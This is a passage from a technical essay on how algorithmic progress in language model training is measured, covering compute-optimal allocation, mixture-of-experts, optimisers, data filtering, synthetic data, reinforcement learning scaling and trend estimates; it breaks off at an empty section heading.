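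The error did little harm at the scale where Kaplan and colleagues made it, and it would have been hard to notice there. At 10^20 FLOP, the wrong allocation raises the loss by about 0.03, which is less than the differences of around 0.05 that they reported between repeated runs of a small model. At 10^23 FLOP, the increase is about 0.11, so the mistake is both more harmful and easier to detect with larger budgets.

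Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at large enough budgets, where models would reach a lower loss than their slowly growing supply of text allowed. They expected the formulas to fail by the time budgets reached about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, though this estimate was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Chinchilla's training budget was about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

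The correction is a clear case of the direct effect, since the same knowledge is worth more to a developer with more compute. Unlike the transformer, which does worse than the LSTM at very small budgets, the best allocation can't do worse than the old rule at any budget. The curves for the best allocation and the old rule come close together only near 10^19 FLOP.

### How large was the gain in practice?

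The calculation assumes that developers followed the 2020 rule exactly, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which recipe many of them used. Porian and colleagues write that the rule influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. But developers didn't follow it very closely, since the models that Hoffmann and colleagues list show that most large models of the period were trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Under the rule as Gundlach and colleagues write it, a model with Gopher's budget would have had about 720 billion parameters and been trained on only 115 billion tokens. By their formula, that model would have wasted a factor of 13 of compute. Gopher itself was smaller and trained on more tokens, and it wasted a factor of about 4. For GPT-3, the corresponding figures are 11 and 3.

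The constants in the loss formula are also in dispute. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann and colleagues' data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. Part of the problem was that the exponent for text had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which shifts that part of the loss by about 13% for a typical dataset. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team later confirmed. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, but the team chose 20, which is about what the refitted constants imply. Gundlach and colleagues used the rounded original constants, so they compared the old rule with an allocation that uses more text than Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

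The old rule is also ambiguous. At 10^21 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues' version gives a model of 7.7 billion parameters, but Hoffmann and colleagues' gives 4.68 billion. The difference appears to come from a correction for batch size. Kaplan and colleagues stated the rule in terms of the least compute that could reach a given loss, which is half the actual compute at the batch size they recommended. Halving the budget before applying the rule gives 4.68 billion. This is closer to the size the 2022 rule recommends, so switching to that rule saves less compute.

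| Training compute | Gundlach and colleagues' formula | With refitted constants | With the smaller 2020 models | With both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.7 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 7.3 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 46 | 17 | 21 | 7.7 |

The gain grows with compute in every column, so its dependence on scale is much more certain than its size. The last column is probably the best estimate of how much strict followers of the 2020 rule lost, and it is well below the published figures. Using this lower estimate in the reconstruction would mainly shift credit from the correction to the transformer, with less effect on total progress, because Gundlach and colleagues derived their "Kaplan" transformer from well-allocated runs.

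The figures for 10^25 FLOP are hypothetical, because Hoffmann and colleagues published the new rule before developers trained models on that scale. Many developers have since trained smaller models on more text than either rule recommends. They pay for the compute used to answer users as well as for training, and a smaller model is cheaper to run. Porian and colleagues described training medium-sized models on more than the optimal amount of text as increasingly common in 2024. They also cite Sardana and Frankle's finding that the best model size is smaller once a developer counts the expected cost of running the model.

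Under the refitted formula, a developer can halve the size of a model and still reach the same loss by training it on 2.5 times as much text, or about 100 tokens per parameter. Training then takes about 26% more compute, but the trained model uses roughly half as much compute for each token it processes. Measured by training compute alone, this sensible choice looks like a small decline in algorithmic efficiency.

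## Experiments on mixture-of-experts, training data and reinforcement learning

Gundlach and colleagues found strong scale dependence in only two changes. However, they assumed a gain for mixture-of-experts without measuring it, left training data out of their totals and did not study reinforcement learning. Other teams have run experiments on these three areas and found that some improvements, but not all, are worth less in larger runs.

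### Mixture-of-experts

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token passes through every layer in full. Most of the parameters are in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after self-attention has gathered information from other tokens. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with many separate networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. Training compute depends on the number of parameters each token uses, so adding experts lets the model store more with few extra FLOP, although the experts take up memory.

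Gundlach and colleagues based their constant gain of 2× on five published comparisons. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) estimated a much larger gain. Their team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, trained over 300 models with budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP. Before comparing designs, they worked out the best learning rate, batch size and division of compute between model size and amount of training text. The gain over dense models was larger when each token used a smaller share of the experts, and it grew with compute for every design.

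For a model that uses 3.1% of its experts per token, with experts of about the best size, their fitted law works out as

**gain ≈ 7.2 × (C/10^22)^0.10**

where C is training compute. (This takes logarithms to base 10 for compute and base 2 for expert size, which reproduces the team's own predictions.) The gain is about 4.6× at 10^20 FLOP and 14× at 10^25.

The team then tested the law at a larger scale by training a sparse model, which has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion per token, and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The final losses differed by about 0.01, and the sparse model scored slightly higher on benchmarks (45.5 against 44.0 on average) with about a seventh of the compute. This supports the predicted size of the gain at one compute level, but a single pair of models can't show how fast the gain grows. Both models were also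 trained on far more text than the 2022 rule recommends, so either kind could have reached the same loss with less compute.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, reported gains of 20× at 10^20 FLOP and over 40× beyond 10^25. They split each expert into smaller ones and sent each token to proportionally more of them, which gives the router finer choices for almost the same compute. They fitted this formula to more than 100 runs:

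L = c + (a + g/G^γ)/N^α + b/D^β

N is the total number of parameters, D the number of tokens and G the number of pieces each full-sized expert is split into. The loss of the sparse models fell faster with extra text than that of the dense ones (β was 0.147 against 0.127) but more slowly with extra parameters (α was 0.115 against 0.126). These differences almost cancel when the exponents are combined by the rule given earlier. Loss falls with compute at an exponent of 0.065 for sparse models and 0.063 for dense ones, so the two curves are nearly parallel.

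With the printed coefficients, the gain rises only from about 19× at 2 × 10^20 FLOP to 28× at 5 × 10^25. Rounding in the third decimal place could explain the difference from the reported 40×, so the data constrain the growth only weakly. The largest model used about 86 million parameters per token, so no sparse run took much more than 7 × 10^19 FLOP.

Krajewski and colleagues' gain is over four times larger than Tian and colleagues' at 10^20 FLOP. Tian and colleagues offer three reasons: the two teams defined expert size differently, Krajewski and colleagues used a sparser design, and Krajewski and colleagues applied the same training settings at every budget. The first two explain little of the gap. Krajewski and colleagues' smallest experts were close to the best size in Tian and colleagues' experiments, and under Tian and colleagues' law, halving the share of experts in use from 1/32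 to 1/64 raises the gain only from 4.6× to 5.5×. Tuning is therefore the most likely cause, though the teams' training text also differed. Tian and colleagues' 7× figure is the safer of the two because they tuned both designs and tested the figure in a large run.

The law may also explain why earlier studies found gains of about 2×. Before 2024, developers usually made each expert as large as the feed-forward layer it replaced. For experts of that size, the law predicts a gain of about 2.6× at 10^22 FLOP, although this extrapolates beyond the sizes the team tested. Forethought's notes cite both papers as evidence that Gundlach and colleagues understate scale dependence. This criticism applies more strongly to their assumption for recent models than to their reconstruction, which ends in 2023.

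The gain from mixture-of-experts still depends on scale much less than the gain from the transformer does. Under Tian and colleagues' law, a tenfold increase in compute raises the mixture-of-experts gain by about 26%, but the transformer's gain over the LSTM rises about 2.4-fold. If compute grew 4.1 times a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, the mixture-of-experts gain over dense transformers would still rise by about 15% a year with no new ideas, instead of staying at 2×.

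An earlier study by Clark and colleagues (2022) found the opposite trend, with dense models overtaking sparse ones at very large sizes. They trained every model on 130 billion tokens, and of the six scaling laws compared in *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025), only theirs has no term for the amount of text. Krajewski and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both think that using the same amount of text for every model explains the result, because sparse models need more text to reach their potential. If so, sparse models' advantage grows only while developers can keep adding text, and it might shrink if they run out.

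### Optimisers in larger runs

The evidence on optimisers is less consistent. Unlike AdamW, the usual choice, newer optimisers such as Muon and SOAP treat a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjust them together. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten carefully tuned optimisers and found that the advantage of the matrix-based ones over AdamW fell from 1.4× in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× in those with 1.2 billion. *Muon* (2025) found that Muon needed 48–52% as much compute as AdamW and that the saving increased slightly with model size. However, the paper reused AdamW's settings for Muon, which Wen and colleagues warn can make comparisons unfair.

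*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a sequel to Wen and colleagues' study, reports that a modified Muon keeps a 20–30% advantage at 1.2 billion parameters and that this advantage grows with longer training. In runs with eight billion parameters and 159 billion tokens, the modified Muon finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's. On scaling curves like those in the previous sections, that is equivalent to training with roughly 1.7 to 2 times the compute. But the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand, so part of the gap could come from a poorly tuned baseline.

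Batch size might explain why Muon helps more in very large runs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that AdamW became unstable as batches grew, while Muon still worked well. In a test that trained a 72-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on a trillion tokens, Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW even with batches twice as large. Tian and colleagues found that the best batch size grows about 2.3-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. An optimiser that tolerates large batches could therefore become more useful as compute grows, even if a comparison at a small, fixed batch size shows a constant gain.

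### Better training data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) argues that better data accounts for most of the recent gains that forecasters credit to algorithms. His main example is Qwen3, an Alibaba model that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite an almost identical architecture. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on more text and, more importantly, on text much closer to benchmark tasks. Millidge presents his claim as a judgement from experience and doesn't measure the effect.

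The clearest experiments come from *DataComp-LM*, a public test in which researchers choose the training text while the training procedure stays fixed. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. They removed spam and duplicates, then trained a simple classifier to recognise text resembling instructions and clear explanations, and kept the 10% of documents it scored highest. When they changed only the examples used to train the classifier, the average score of seven-billion-parameter models ranged from 34.7 to 41.0.

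A model the team trained on its best dataset scored 50.8% on the MMLU exam benchmark, compared with 45.8% for Llama 2 7B, and used a seventh of the compute. A longer run reached 63.7%, close to Llama 3 8B's 66.2%, with 6.6 times less compute. These comparisons are between complete models, so differences other than data may have contributed. Gundlach and colleagues note that most older web datasets in the study differed in efficiency by no more than a factor of three.

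Millidge suggested a more direct test, training old and new model recipes on old and new data with equal compute. Patel and Han did this a year later, in the study where they estimated a 3.7× gain from model recipes. Over the same six years, improvements to public datasets gave a 12× gain. The oldest dataset contained about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest drew on the whole web and used a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

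Patel and Han conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, since adding a model effect to a data effect explained 88% of the variation in scores. But switching both the recipe and the data gave a compute gain of about 15×, a third of the 44× implied by multiplying the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to a transformer.

The benchmark also affects how large the data gain appears. Patel and Han used ten sets of fairly easy questions, mostly multiple choice. A dataset that added scientific papers, patents and computer code did worse on these than plain web pages, though they expect tests of coding or problem solving to favour different data. Part of the 12× therefore reflects a better match between the text and the test. Millidge makes the same point about Qwen3, which he suspects contains less information about obscure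 internet forums than Llama 2 does. Few users would object to that trade, but it makes "the same level of ability" harder to define than the same pretraining loss.

### When filtering stops helping

Careful data selection helps a small model because it has little capacity to spare for poor text. A larger model can absorb more of it, and a filter that discards most of the web eventually leaves the model training on the same pages repeatedly. Patel and Han therefore suspect that their gain from data would shrink in larger runs, while the gain from model recipes would grow.

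In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested the first part of this idea. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as needed, and measured loss on three other collections. Models with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, regardless of training length. With 330 million or more, the unfiltered text overtook all five filtered versions after enough training.

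Adding pages with the words in random order to the training data made small models worse, but larger models, with 330 million parameters, eventually did better than they had on the original text alone. A shuffled sentence about Paris still shows that "Paris" and "France" tend to appear together.

The crossover depends on compute per available token, so it comes at larger budgets when more text is available. For a model with one billion parameters, unfiltered text became better than filtered text after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three passes through two billion, or ten passes through ten billion. From this pattern, Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens without a filter would become the best choice at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training run so far. This extrapolates far beyond their experiments. Filtering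 is therefore still worthwhile today, though its advantage may already be smaller in the largest runs.

DataComp-LM seems to conflict with this, because its datasets kept roughly the same ranking at every scale. Scores from models with about 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores from seven-billion-parameter models that took nearly 300 times as much compute. But DataComp-LM also enlarged the pool of available text in step with training, to about 57 tokens for every token used. It therefore didn't test filters in the situation where Mohri and colleagues found that they fail, when developers have so little text that they must either accept poor text or repeat good text many times. A developer with plenty of unused text can test filters on small models, but one that is running out may need large experiments.

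The same pattern appeared earlier in models that combine images and text. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found that keeping only the best 10–20% of examples worked well in short training runs, while looser filters worked better in longer ones. Selecting data can also change the slope of a scaling curve. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that removing a topic from the training text made loss on that topic fall more slowly as compute increased, so the removal hurt performance on the topic more at larger scales.

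The evidence suggests that the gains from filtering, which are part of measured algorithmic progress, are largest in small runs, the reverse of the transformer's pattern. However, Mohri and colleagues tested only dense models without synthetic text. New sources of text could also behave differently from filters, since they add information instead of removing it.

### Compute hidden in synthetic data

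Some data gains also depend on compute not counted in the training budget. Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", either from the teacher's text or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each token. The usual figure for training compute covers only the student's run.

Suppose a teacher model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, so the text takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP to generate. Training a student model with five billion parameters on that text takes 3 × 10^22 FLOP. If the student performs as well as a model that needs 3 × 10^23 FLOP on ordinary web text, the apparent gain is 10×. Including the compute used to generate the text reduces the gain to 1.3×, and this figure excludes the compute used to train the teacher.

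Counting all the compute behind synthetic text against one student model would overcount it if many models use the same text, and no accounting rule is clearly right. But leaving it out exaggerates how much algorithmic progress has reduced the compute needed for small models, because their quality partly depends on someone else's large training run. Patel and Han avoided the problem by not testing synthetic data, so their 12× gain doesn't show how much it has contributed. Compute figures also leave out the large sums that, as Millidge points out, AI companies pay experts to write questions, answers and examples of reasoning.

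### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, a language model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Many methods compare each attempt's score with the average score for that problem. If every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing from the problem.

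A model that solves a problem 10% of the time has an 81% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If its success rate is 0.1%, that chance is only 1.6%, and most of the compute used for reinforcement learning goes to attempts from which the model learns nothing. Better pretraining can therefore make reinforcement learning effective where it was nearly useless before, without any change to the method. Millidge thinks this is partly why reinforcement learning began to work well when it did. Developers can reduce the problem by starting with easier tasks or giving credit for partial success, so there is no fixed amount of compute at which reinforcement learning becomes effective.

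Once a model can learn, the question is how much a better recipe helps as training continues. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is now the compute used for reinforcement learning alone, R0 is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total improvement, and B sets how sharply the curve rises. Some changes to a recipe mainly make the model learn faster, by changing B or C_mid, while others raise A.

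These changes affect the compute-equivalent gain differently. If a new recipe only halves C_mid, it needs half the compute to reach any given level of performance, so the gain is a constant 2×. If it raises B, the gain grows with compute, as it did for the transformer. If it raises the ceiling, the gain grows without limit. For example, if two recipes both have R0 = 0, B = 1 and C_mid = 1, but the old one has a ceiling of 60% and the new one a ceiling of 70%, the gain is 7/(6 − C), where C is the new recipe's compute. The gain is 1.4 at C = 1 and 7 at C = 5. At C = 6, the new recipe reaches 60%, which the old one can't reach with any finite amount of compute.

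Larger models also make better use of reinforcement learning. Later versions of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) cover experiments by Khatri and colleagues that used over 400,000 GPU-hours. A large mixture-of-experts model needed one-sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match a dense model with eight billion parameters, and then surpassed it. The comparison leaves out pretraining compute, so it can't show that the larger model used less compute overall.

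Telling a higher ceiling from faster learning requires long runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears only late in training, beyond most researchers' budgets. Before then, a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits about as well as the S-shaped curve. Both predicted results reliably in mathematics up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but less reliably in coding and planning. A team with a small budget might therefore see two recipes improve at similar rates and be unable to tell that one will soon plateau.

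Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was worth about a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. This is a single figure, and according to Forethought's notes, no published function shows how the gain from reinforcement learning varies with compute. Khatri and colleagues' curves come closest, but they describe success on new problems of the same kind as the training problems. Much of reinforcement learning's value may come from helping models with unfamiliar tasks, for which researchers have no agreed measure. Forethought considers strong scale dependence likely, and the fact that models need some early success to learn from supports that view, but the evidence doesn't yet show how large the effect is.

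## What trend estimates from released models show

Most published rates of algorithmic progress come from data on released models, not from experiments. For each model, researchers record the release date, an estimate of training compute and a test score. They then work out how much less compute later models needed for the same score. Epoch AI's essay describes two methods. The simpler one is to pick a score, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. The other is to use all the models to fit a formula that predicts performance from compute and release date.

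These studies cover training runs far larger than academics can afford, and they capture improvements that companies never publish. But compute grew and algorithms improved in the same years, so the estimated contribution of each depends largely on the formula researchers choose.

### The baseline estimate of 3× a year

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, the 2024 study behind the 22,000× figure, is still the usual baseline. Its team collected over 400 models from about 200 papers and had enough information to use 231. They measured loss on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two collections of text that researchers have used for many years. Their formula extends Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law with a term for time:

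L = (A/N^α)·e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β)·e^(−b·t)

N and D are again parameters and training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. The constants a and b set how fast the two parts of the loss shrink each year when model size and data stay the same. A year of progress therefore has the same effect as multiplying N by e^(a/α) and D by e^(b/β). Since training compute is about 6ND, effective compute grows by a factor of e^(a/α + b/β) a year. The team left out the floor E because they couldn't estimate it precisely from their data.

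With this formula, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×), which most later writers round to 3×. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives the 22,000× total for 2014 to 2023, though others often cite it for 2012 to 2023. The total is very sensitive to the halving time. Over nine years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives about 7,400×, 14.3 months gives about 190×, and 4.5 months gives about 17 million×. The team also cautioned that no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000×.

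Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same nine years, so it contributed more than algorithms did. The team also divided the fall in loss between compute and algorithms using Shapley values, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. Compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement, depending on which models they compared.

To estimate the transformer's share, the team modeled it as lowering the loss by a fixed percentage. The best fit was 4.6%, equivalent to a compute gain of 7.2× (3.3× to 45.7×), or about 20% of all algorithmic progress on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues put the share at 72%. The estimates differ partly because the 2024 team compared transformers with the best published alternatives, while Gundlach and colleagues used a plain LSTM. The fixed percentage may also contribute, because it shifts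 the loss curve without making it steeper. The estimated gain therefore barely changes with scale, from 6.6× at 10^22 FLOP to 7.2× at 10^25. If the transformer's real advantage grew as training runs got larger, that growth could only have shown up in the time trend.

### How a time trend absorbs gains from larger runs

In the 2024 formula, a and b are the same for every model released in a given year, whatever its size. The team knew this might be wrong, so they tried about 90 versions of the formula, including some in which the exponents α and β changed over time, and tested how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. The versions with changing exponents did nearly as well as the preferred one. We therefore can't tell from the data whether better algorithms shifted the loss curves or made them steeper, and the 3× figure comes from assuming that they shifted the curves.

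To see how much this could matter, suppose that every developer switches from the LSTM to the transformer and then never improves anything again. Using Gundlach and colleagues' fitted exponents for the LSTM (0.067) and the retro transformer (0.089), the gain over the LSTM grows as C^0.33, where C is the compute of the new model. The measured rate of progress then depends entirely on how fast developers increase their budgets:

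| Growth in training compute per year | Measured progress against the LSTM | Measured progress against the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1× | 59% a year | none |
| 2× | 26% a year | none |
| No growth | none | none |

The first row is close to the 63% a year in Gundlach and colleagues' mixture-of-experts example. On a logarithmic scale, 63% a year is about half of the 2.7× in the 2024 study. A single change of method followed by rapid spending could therefore produce much of the historical trend.

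A statistical fit would probably attribute less than this to time, because it chooses one exponent for all the models instead of using the LSTM as its only reference. If it settled on 0.078, halfway between the two exponents, it would attribute about 22% a year to time. If the dataset contained large and small runs from every year, the fit could reveal this mistake, since later transformers would do no better than earlier ones of the same size. But the largest runs are also the latest, a correlation the team listed among the study's limitations.

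A separate estimate used only the 127 models that weren't transformers. It gave a halving time of 8.8 months, almost the same as before, but the confidence interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so the result can't even rule out that algorithms got worse.

### Differences between developers

A second problem is that some developers have better algorithms than others in the same year. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that developers choose their budgets after seeing how well their methods work. If the developers with the best algorithms also use the most data, the fit attributes to data some of the improvement that came from algorithms, and the estimate of progress is too low. If they use less data because they can outperform competitors without it, the estimate is too high.

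Either could be true. Companies with good data pipelines tend to be good at algorithms too, but a company that can release the leading model on a modest budget has little reason to spend more. Scale-dependent algorithms would favour the first pattern, because a developer that has one gets more from a large run than its competitors do.

Whitfill simulated the bias using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study. He set the true rate of progress at 45% a year. The estimated rate was 16.5% when the correlation between data and algorithmic quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much algorithms differ between developers, which he had to assume.

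He also roughly estimates the actual error. In controlled experiments, loss falls with data at an exponent of about 0.37, but the 2024 study found about 0.04. The rate of progress is the time trend divided by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate nine times too high. Correcting the whole trend this way would reduce the estimated progress from 2.7× a year to about 12% a year. Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 study, called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in his essay for Epoch AI.

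The factor of nine is probably much too large, because the two exponents describe different curves. The experiments measure how fast the loss above the floor shrinks, while the 2024 study left out the floor, which makes a curve look flatter. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, raising the data for a very large model from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers the loss from 2.34 to 2.03. Without a floor, that drop corresponds to an exponent of 0.06, although the formula's exponent is 0.28. The 2024 team also reported that adding a floor hardly changed their halving time. Whitfill calls the calculation a first pass and lists selection as one of many possible reasons for the gap. Selection can bias the estimate in principle, but the size and direction of the bias are unknown.

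### Faster rates in later studies

Loss on old text collections is a poor measure of reasoning models, so later studies use benchmarks. Models soon get nearly everything right on any single benchmark, which leaves too short a period to show a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability, and scores rise along an S-shaped curve as capability increases.

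They then assumed that capability equals k·ln(C) + b, where C is training compute, k is the return to more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four sizes that Meta trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, a year. Among the models with the best algorithms for their time, it fell by a factor of about 9 a year.

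The estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k, which measures how fast a model family's capability rises with compute. Using only LLaMA 2 gives 4× a year, and using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 20×. LLaMA 3.1 has the lowest k of the three families. Taken literally, this means its recipe helps small models more than large ones, the opposite of what happened with the transformer. This is weak evidence, because each family has only four models and the team offers no explanation for the low value.

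Ho and colleagues calculate that algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if compute stayed fixed, just over half the 0.55 units a year by which the best models improved. This estimate assumes that new algorithms leave k unchanged. If they raise k, then b also includes extra gains that depend on compute growing, and progress with fixed compute would be slower than 0.3 units a year. Ho and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say they lacked the data to test for it.

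*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports the highest rates. It applies the line-drawing method to models from 2023 to 2025, at a range of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. The median line falls by 16× a year. The average rate, weighted by the author's judgement of each line's reliability, is 57× a year, which the title rounds to 60×.

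| Method | Compute reduction per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, preferred formula | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Loss, ten best-fitting formulas | 2.9× | 1.6–256× |
| Benchmarks, most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Benchmarks, best algorithms for their time | 9× | 3–40× |
| Catch-up, median line | 16× | |
| Catch-up, weighted average | 57× | 2–30,000× for single lines |

Unlike the other quantities, catch-up progress measures how quickly the training compute needed to reproduce an existing capability falls. Followers know that the result is possible, and they can train on text written by the model they are copying without counting that model's training compute in their own total. The trend line also falls steeply if the first model to reach a score was inefficient. xAI's Grok 3 set the starting point for one line, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with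 far less estimated compute, a drop too large to come from a week of algorithmic progress. Removing Grok 3 and one other model with high training compute lowers the average from 57× to 44× but leaves the median at 16×. Later models also do more reasoning before they answer, which improves their scores without adding to training compute.

However, the direct effect can't explain a fast catch-up rate. A fixed set of algorithms needs a fixed amount of compute to reach a given score, so without new discoveries that amount would stay the same no matter how quickly the largest runs grew. The trend also moves towards smaller runs, where scale-dependent methods help least. Even after generous deductions for copying and inefficient starting points, a rate of 16× suggests that developers kept finding real improvements in algorithms or data. A comparison in Epoch AI's essay supports this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b,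 released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but does much better on the MMLU exam benchmark, which implies a gain of 2–5× a year. Ho guesses that the rate for all training, including reinforcement learning, is 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate lies between 2× and 50×.

### Were there enough algorithmic improvements?

A rate of 10× a year implies a millionfold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to believe because the two models' designs aren't very different. The self-described non-expert whose forum post doubted the LSTM reconstruction thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm amount to the transformer plus perhaps another factor of 10 since 2018. A factor of 10 over eight years is only about 33% a year.

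The author puts other improvements into four groups: methods for handling long texts, better use of hardware, better data, and changes such as reinforcement learning that are hard to express as efficiency. On this view, the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of two scale-dependent changes, the transformer and the 2022 correction, whose value grew as companies spent more. The author also doubts a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about 4× a year, which would compound to about 16,000× over seven years. Some readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, which may be faster than in the past.

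As a check, the author looks at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. This 600-fold drop corresponds to the cost halving every nine months. Cheaper hardware and far better training text account for some of the drop, but nobody has measured the separate contributions. The drop is therefore compatible with both the author's modest estimate of algorithmic progress and larger estimates.

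Critics of the post objected that Gundlach and colleagues tested only a handful of components, while recent models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 contain dozens of newer ones. In response, the author raised the allowance for improvements after the transformer from 3–5× to 10×. Hans Gundlach replied that most of the newer components fall outside the period his team set out to explain. Another objection was that the first version of the post attributed up to 20× to better use of chips. According to published figures, the share of a chip's peak speed that large runs achieve has varied by less than a factor of two in six years, though engineers may have worked hard just to keep that share steady as clusters grew.

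A third criticism is that estimates of algorithmic progress should include reinforcement learning, because a small model trained with it can match a much larger one trained without it. This seems right wherever the larger model could eventually reach the same score. Including reinforcement learning would raise the estimate for recent years, when developers used it most heavily, but would barely change the 2012–2023 trend.

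In their experiments, Patel and Han found gains of 3.7× from model recipes and 12× from data, which broadly supports the breakdown. If their results carry over to company models, the transformer's growing advantage and better data have both inflated what forecasters call algorithmic progress, but only the transformer's advantage depends on larger training runs.

### Comparing algorithms every few months

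Companies can avoid much of the problem with long trends by comparing each new set of algorithms with the one just before it. Davidson argues that they probably do, and that scale dependence therefore distorts their internal figures very little. In his hypothetical example, described earlier, the gain from the 2026 algorithms was 3.3× at the 2026 budget of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and 2.5× at the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP, so tripling the budget inflated the result by about a third.

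The example is, if anything, unfavourable to Davidson's case. A gain that rises by a third when compute triples grows as C^0.26. This is nearly as steep as the transformer's gain over the LSTM (C^0.33) and much steeper than the gain from mixture-of-experts in Tian and colleagues' experiments (C^0.10). One year of ordinary improvements is unlikely to depend on scale almost as much as the transformer did. If these improvements behaved like mixture-of-experts, tripling the budget would inflate the gain by only 12%.

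More frequent comparisons reduce the inflation further. If the company compares its algorithms every quarter instead of every year, each comparison covers a quarter of the year's growth in compute and roughly a quarter of the change in slope. With Davidson's numbers, each quarterly gain is less than 2% higher than it would be if the new algorithms were run on the previous quarter's budget, and the four gains together are about 7% too high.

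The quarterly figures still overstate what the company would have achieved if its budget had stayed at the January level all year. The algorithms it found in December were tested at December's budget, where they were worth more, so the product of the four gains is about 18% too high. Frequent comparison thus removes only about half of the bias in estimating how much past progress needed growing compute. It works better for estimating how fast progress would continue if compute stopped growing today, provided that the flow of new ideas didn't slow down.

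That proviso concerns the research effect, which no choice of baseline can remove. If the company found last quarter's improvements because it had more compute for experiments, those improvements will appear in the figures as ordinary algorithmic progress at any budget.

Davidson also guesses that companies' rumoured gains of 10× a year come from calculations like the one that gave 3.3×, and he calls on companies to publish the fixed-budget version as well. Until they do, outsiders have to rely on long-run trends, where the bias is much larger. His illustrative figures for mixture-of-experts are a gain of 1.1× at 10^20 FLOP and 4× at 10^25, which imply that a thousandfold increase in compute would roughly double the gain from this one method.

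### Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP

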